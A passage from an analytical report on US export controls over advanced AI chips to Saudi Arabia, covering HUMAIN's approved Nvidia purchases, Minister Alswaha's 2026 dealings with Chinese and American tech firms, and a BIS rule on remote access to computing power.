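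The AI agreement was part of a package that also covered defence, nuclear energy and critical minerals. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) called it a memorandum of understanding that would give the kingdom American AI systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". On 19 November Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The memorandum and the partnership may be the same document, although Mogielnicki lists them as separate steps on successive days.

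The two governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) said the partnership covered the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI infrastructure and applications, training and investment. Saudi Arabia would contribute land, energy and its location, and the resulting data centres would serve "local, regional, and global demand". The statement referred to "shared security commitments" but did not mention China, Huawei or export licences. It also did not exclude any customers, which matters for remote access because the governments expected foreigners to use the data centres.

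Alswaha did not sign the partnership, but his ministry promoted it. In a statement reported in *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership* (Gad, 2025), the ministry listed the partnership's aims as supplying advanced processors, building data centres across the kingdom, and joint research and knowledge transfer, which Alswaha had also wanted from Huawei.

Alswaha's most visible role that week was moderating a session with Musk and Huang at the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington on 19 November. Musk announced a 500-megawatt computing project in Saudi Arabia, and Huang described Nvidia's work with HUMAIN. Shimabukuro (2025) informally transcribed a video of the session but left out Alswaha's comments, and no full transcript of them appears to be public. The two executives' transcribed remarks range from humanoid robots to data centres in space but do not mention export controls or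 China.

According to the ministry's paraphrase, *Elon Musk and Jensen Huang Announce Supercomputing Projects and Advanced Technologies* (2025), Alswaha presented Saudi work on using AI to discover materials and on tiny robots to treat genetic diseases. He closed by calling the day's announcements a concrete step towards a future built on advanced computing and international partnerships. As in May, the public account of his remarks includes no answer to American worries about China.

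### The Commerce Department's approval

The approval came the same day. The Commerce Department had emailed reporters a statement by late afternoon in Washington, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). HUMAIN and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which allowed for other processors, such as AMD's. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025), a CNBC story, valued 35,000 chips at an estimated $1 billion and called the decision a major reversal, because the United States had balked at exporting directly to state-backed AI companies.

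Some reports give different quantities. investingLive reported 35,000 GB300 "servers", which would mean far more chips. But CNBC's estimate works out at about $29,000 each, which is plausible for a chip and much too low for a server. Al Majalla put the Saudi purchase at nearly 18,000 chips, which is probably the first phase that Nvidia announced in May.

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them. The department said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would keep monitoring compliance. That wording suggests some details were still open when the department announced the approvals. People familiar with the agreements told Hawkins that the agreements included terms to prevent diversion to foreign adversaries, but declined to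 specify them. investingLive's summary mentioned safeguards against diversion to China or Huawei. No public version of the conditions addresses Chinese companies renting the chips remotely.

On the day of the approval, HUMAIN (2025) announced that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia processors over three years. The 35,000 approved were just under 6% of that. The actual shortfall was smaller, because HUMAIN planned to put an unspecified number of the 600,000 in data centres in the United States, where it would not need an export licence.

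The 35,000 chips approved for HUMAIN were nearly twice the number needed for the first cluster it planned with Musk's company xAI, which would use about 18,000 GB300s. Amazon's cloud business planned to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia processors in Riyadh, more than four times the number approved for HUMAIN, though Amazon might get its own licences. The Middle East Institute estimated that a gigawatt of computing capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, a small part of the more than 500 megawatts planned for HUMAIN and xAI's flagship site.

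The department did not give a delivery date. In December, Al Majalla still described the approval as preliminary in one passage, but reported in another that Washington had begun to issue licences.

### Arguments for and against the approval

Sacks argued that selling chips to the Gulf would keep China out of the region's AI market, saying that the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East" (Fast Company, 2025). HUMAIN's promise gives this some support, since a large state-backed buyer gave up Huawei equipment while seeking American chips. But Huawei remained elsewhere in the kingdom, and the Fast Company article expressed doubt that any number of chips would win the Gulf states away from China.

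Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued more broadly in January 2026 that the United States needed to add computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China, and that American companies could use secure data centres in the Gulf to serve customers in Asia and Africa. He accepted that 35,000 chips was a modest number but thought the approval mattered because it established a legal mechanism for much larger exports. That mechanism is also a reason for people who distrust the Gulf governments to oppose even a small first sale.

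Some national security officials in the Trump administration distrusted them. According to Hawkins, they pointed to the Gulf's continuing ties with Beijing and feared that the chips, or AI systems built with them, could help China's military. The Carnegie Endowment's earlier warning about handing control of the technology to Gulf governments still applied, and restrictions on Chinese equipment and users do not address that risk.

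The small size of the approval partly answers both objections. Mogielnicki asked whether the two sides had privately agreed a longer schedule of exports or whether Washington had made a small gesture to preserve its leverage. If it was a gesture, American officials could see how HUMAIN handled the first chips before allowing more. That would be sensible, provided BIS can detect a breach, even one in which no chip leaves the building. Outsiders cannot judge whether BIS can do so while the conditions are secret. Soliman, who supported the exports, also wanted the government to publish the requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, mainly so that companies could invest with more certainty.

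HUMAIN's later plans also bear on Sacks's argument. In *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, an interview with Martin, Amin discussed plans for the company to become a kind of "Switzerland" for open AI models, outside the rivalry between the United States and China. That would not break his promise about Huawei equipment, but it falls well short of excluding China.

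## 2026: Alswaha's dealings with Chinese and American AI companies

At the start of 2026, HUMAIN had permission to buy 35,000 American chips and had promised not to buy equipment from Huawei. Alswaha, who had made no such promise, met AI companies in China in July and their competitors in California in September.

### The July visit to China

On 21 June Alswaha and the Chinese ambassador, Chang Hua, discussed joint projects between Saudi institutions and leading Chinese technology companies, according to MCIT's *Alswaha Discusses Strengthening Digital Economy Cooperation and Digital Talent Development* (2026). About three weeks later he led a delegation of digital, space and cybersecurity officials to Shenzhen. MCIT's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants, Visits KAUST Innovation Hub* (2026), dated 10 July, reports that he talked there to David Wang of Huawei about expanding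 cooperation in AI and cloud computing. He also met 20 Saudi students who had finished an AI training programme hosted by Huawei. The ministry's summary of his 2023 talks with Huawei's founder listed digital infrastructure and training, but not AI.

In Shenzhen he also met with UBTECH, a robot maker, and Chen Ning of Intellifusion. He and Chen considered joint work on computer vision, smart cities and AI inference chips. An inference chip runs a finished model, for example to answer a question or recognise a face. Training a large model usually takes far more computing power.

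MCIT's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Government Officials and Leading Technology Companies* (2026), dated 14 July, describes the rest of the trip. Alswaha and the science minister, Yin Hejun, discussed technology transfer, exchanges of skilled workers and a larger presence for Chinese technology companies in the kingdom. He talked about space technology with Shan Zhongde, head of China's space agency. With executives of Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi language model, he discussed building such models and bringing them to market.

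At least two of these companies have been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List of restricted foreign organisations. The department added Huawei in May 2019, and added Intellifusion in 2020 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A listing does not bar a Saudi minister from meeting a company or, in general, a Saudi buyer from purchasing its products. But anyone in the kingdom who bought advanced Chinese AI chips would have to consider the BIS warning of May 2025 about the risks of using them.

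The two summaries of the trip do not quote Alswaha, report a contract, or mention HUMAIN or American export controls. The talks with Intellifusion were probably the most awkward for Washington, because American influence over Saudi AI plans depends on the kingdom having no good substitute for American chips. But discussing joint initiatives is far from having a substitute, and inference chips would not replace the processors HUMAIN wanted for training.

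### Alswaha's remarks in August

Alswaha spoke publicly about China on 30 August, at a government press conference in Riyadh the day before LEAP, the kingdom's annual technology conference. He was answering a question from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which published his answer mostly in paraphrase. According to Xinhua's *Saudi communications minister eyes stronger sci-tech cooperation with China* (2026), he praised Chinese work in AI, mathematics and physics, called China's progress a "great wave of knowledge and technological advancement", and said Saudi Arabia had learned a lot from China and valued the partnership.

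In Xinhua's longer Arabic report, *وزير الاتصالات السعودي يشيد بالتقدم العلمي والتقني للصين ويؤكد تعزيز الشراكة معها* (2026), Alswaha says AI algorithms come down to matrices and equations, so China's many mathematicians give it an advantage. He also says Western media follow each new Chinese model closely. The English report says he "expects to further collaborate" with Chinese technology companies, while the Arabic one says, slightly more firmly, that the kingdom will strengthen that cooperation.

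Alswaha's remarks fit what he had said about Chinese companies in 2019 and 2023, and he made them after HUMAIN had accepted American conditions. However, a Chinese state agency had an incentive to ask a question that invited praise and to print the warmest parts of the reply, and a minister was unlikely to criticize China in his answer. He doesn't mention the American conditions in either report.

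### The deals at LEAP

Several Chinese companies announced Saudi business that week:

- BytePlus, the business cloud arm of TikTok's owner ByteDance, is setting up cloud facilities in Riyadh with Mobily, a Saudi telecoms company. They will be its first in the region.
- Tencent Cloud obtained a Saudi operating licence to serve clients in government and finance. Tencent had already invested $150 million in the kingdom.
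- HUMAIN commissioned an Arabic-language model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax.
- WeRide planned to increase its fleet of driverless taxis in Riyadh to as many as 10,000.
- Lenovo expected to begin mass production of a laptop in Riyadh by the end of the year.

Semafor's *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports the BytePlus deal, and its *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports the HUMAIN and WeRide deals. The communications regulator, which Alswaha chairs, probably issued the Tencent licence, though Semafor does not name the issuer.

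American companies remained much larger investors. Semafor wrote that they still dominated the industry, and that Amazon's cloud business was building data centres worth $5.3 billion in the kingdom. Musk's xAI also announced at LEAP that its first data centre outside the United States would be in Saudi Arabia.

The same article reports that, as part of the deal to secure its export licences, HUMAIN will not allow Chinese frontier models (the most advanced ones) to be trained on its computing capacity. The Commerce Department had not published this condition. The condition goes further than the promise about Huawei because it covers remote access. For example, a company in Shenzhen could not rent HUMAIN's processors to train its next leading model. But the condition, as reported, covers only the training of frontier models, and HUMAIN's chief executive said the company would offer customers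 Chinese open-source models on its Saudi data centres.

Neither Semafor article includes comment from an American official. Semafor itself guesses that the deals "may perk up ears in Washington", because the Trump administration had offered chips to the Gulf partly on terms meant to keep Chinese technology companies out.

### The September visit to Silicon Valley

Eight days after LEAP opened, Alswaha was in California. His meetings on the first day covered investment, computing power and the growth of Saudi start-ups, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Communications Minister Discusses Strengthening Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships in Silicon Valley* (2026). Al-Kinani (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* that on 9 September he met venture capital firms and leaders from OpenAI, Dell and Cognition, which makes AI coding software.

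Alswaha met the chip companies on the fourth day. The fullest account is *السعودية توسع شراكات الذكاء الاصطناعي وأشباه الموصلات* (2026), a report in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah. He and Jensen Huang discussed how to expand HUMAIN's Nvidia data centres faster and adopt Nvidia's next generation of products. He and Lip-Bu Tan of Intel discussed using Intel technology in HUMAIN's infrastructure and a Saudi role for Intel Foundry, which makes chips for other companies. He also asked Antonio Neri, who runs the server maker HPE, about extending its Saudi manufacturing to AI equipment.

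In return, he offered the companies computing capacity, capital and access to markets, which Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) calls an "integrated model". An American AI company short of electricity could run its models in Saudi data centres, raise money from Saudi investors and sell to other markets from the kingdom. The government was also a potential customer, since it was expanding its use of generative AI in fields such as healthcare and logistics.

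Arab News puts the planned computing capacity at more than 14 gigawatts, about 200 times what HUMAIN's 35,000 approved chips would use. American companies can install their own chips in some of that space, but they also need Washington's permission. Alswaha was offering capacity that the kingdom could not fill with American processors without many more approvals from the US government.

### Hedging, or keeping the two apart?

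The two trips may mean that Saudi Arabia is hedging, seeking American chips while keeping Chinese suppliers interested in case the United States refuses to sell more or attaches terms the kingdom dislikes. People with knowledge of Saudi policy described roughly this plan to Semafor in 2024. Alternatively, the kingdom may be keeping the two countries' technology apart, with American chips in protected data centres and Chinese products wherever no American chip is at risk.

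Different purchases would be expected under these readings. A country that is hedging would probably look for Chinese versions of whatever Washington could withhold, above all AI chips and the cloud services built on them. If it only wants separation, it has no special reason to do so and would probably buy Chinese goods where they are cheap or good.

The signed deals are mostly consistent with keeping Chinese and American technology separate. Driverless taxis and laptops do not replace an Nvidia data centre, and HUMAIN has barred the one use of its chips that probably worries Washington most. The deals also have a commercial explanation that does not involve Washington. James Kynge, a China specialist at the research institute Chatham House, told Semafor that other countries would see Gulf buyers getting "cheap, high tech" from China and want the same. Karim Alwadi, an academic in Beijing,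 pointed to Gulf state funds and family offices willing to invest alongside Chinese companies and share their costs.

The talks are more consistent with hedging. Alswaha discussed AI chips with Intellifusion and AI cloud services with Huawei, both possible alternatives to what HUMAIN buys from American companies. BytePlus's cloud in Riyadh could become another, depending on which chips it uses. If the United States cut off supplies, the kingdom would already have contacts with other potential suppliers.

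HUMAIN's separation from Chinese AI is also only partial. The company keeps Chinese equipment and Chinese frontier training out of its data centres, but it plans to run Chinese models in them and has ordered one from MiniMax. A model that HUMAIN downloads and runs itself gives its Chinese developer no computing power. But it does help Chinese models spread, and Sacks had argued that the United States would win by having the world build on American technology.

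On balance, HUMAIN practises separation, while the kingdom as a whole is hedging. HUMAIN's restrictions support this hedging by letting Alswaha keep dealing with Huawei without putting the chip licences at immediate risk. A large Saudi order for Chinese AI chips would be much stronger evidence of hedging than any of his meetings, but no such order is public.

HUMAIN's promise about Huawei does not bind Alswaha, so neither trip breaks it. In California he was helping HUMAIN get more Nvidia chips. During LEAP, however, his ministry and HUMAIN signed an agreement to work together on AI infrastructure and look for partnerships and investments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026). If the ministry brought Huawei into a joint project, HUMAIN would find it harder to claim that it had nothing to do with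 the minister's Chinese partners.

### Easier access for the United Arab Emirates

On 10 July, the date of the ministry's report on the Huawei meeting, the United States loosened its export controls for the neighbouring United Arab Emirates. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies can now get advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the Emirates, such as Amazon and xAI.

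There is no sign that Saudi Arabia received the same treatment. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored its earlier licence requirements in November for the groups of countries they had covered. Saudi Arabia was on the 2023 list of those countries. Amazon therefore presumably still has to apply for a licence to equip a data centre in Riyadh, though it no longer has to for one in Abu Dhabi.

Freifeld links Washington's decision to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran, and the same announcement made it easier to export military equipment and satellites. G42's break with Chinese suppliers, which went further than anything Saudi Arabia has promised, may also have helped the Emirates. But Washington's different treatment of the two countries may have little to do with Huawei.

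### How many chips have arrived

Some American chips are working in Saudi Arabia, but there appears to be no public count of HUMAIN's deliveries. The clearest evidence is an announcement by AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN at the time of LEAP that a system built on AMD's MI355X processors was live and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030.

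The public record on Nvidia consists mainly of plans. In October HUMAIN announced an expansion of up to 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The expansion would use about 6,000 Blackwell-generation processors, with installation due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, and about 21,000 newer Vera Rubin processors in 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). The Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements.

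HUMAIN did not make clear whether these 27,000 processors were part of its earlier targets or additional to them. It is also unclear how they relate to the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved. The department measured its approval in GB300 equivalents, so a more powerful chip would presumably use up more of the allowance. These reports also do not show whether the 18,000-GB300 supercomputer that Nvidia announced in May 2025 is running.

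On 9 November a state infrastructure fund agreed to provide HUMAIN with up to $667 million in financing, according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), so money does not seem to be the main obstacle.

### The November rule on remote access

A week later BIS issued the rule that most directly affects how Saudi data centres can use their chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign data centre could therefore generally rent American chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them. The exceptions were uses BIS had singled out, such as military intelligence, and any limits in the data centre's own licence.

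BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips that it knows will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary in Riyadh or Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. BIS will judge each application individually.

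Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure that the AI diffusion rule used for its national caps. At Rhodium Group's conversion rate, that is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. GB300s are faster, so HUMAIN could cross the threshold by renting out less than 2% of its 35,000. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

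The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If HUMAIN filled a data centre with work for Saudi banks and a year later rented 2,000 of its processors to a company in Shenzhen, it would need an American licence even though no chip had moved. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

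Saudi operators therefore have to find out who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, then either keep Chinese use below the threshold or apply for a licence. Meeting the condition HUMAIN had already accepted is not always enough. If a Chinese company rented 5,000 processors in Riyadh to run a chatbot, HUMAIN would need a licence even though the company was not training a frontier model. A smaller rental could fall below the threshold but still breach HUMAIN's condition if the customer used it to help train such a model.

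The LEAP deals are harder cases. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees next. Mobily could perhaps supply American computing power to ByteDance for that purpose, but not in large amounts for training a language model. If MiniMax trained its Arabic model on HUMAIN's chips, the new rule might apply only if HUMAIN was supplying the computing power "to or for" a Chinese company rather than using it itself. MiniMax could avoid the question by training the model elsewhere. If BytePlus and Tencent use Chinese chips in the kingdom, the rule does not apply to them.

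BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or Entity List designations. This concerns Alswaha directly because he chairs the regulator that oversees Saudi communications companies. BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher risk of diversion and imposed new licence requirements on them. Saudi Arabia is not on that list, but this is only mildly reassuring because exporters already needed a licence to send chips there.

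Neither Alswaha nor HUMAIN appears to have responded publicly to the rule. They may see little to gain from objecting, since HUMAIN had already accepted some limits on Chinese customers and wants many more licences. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.
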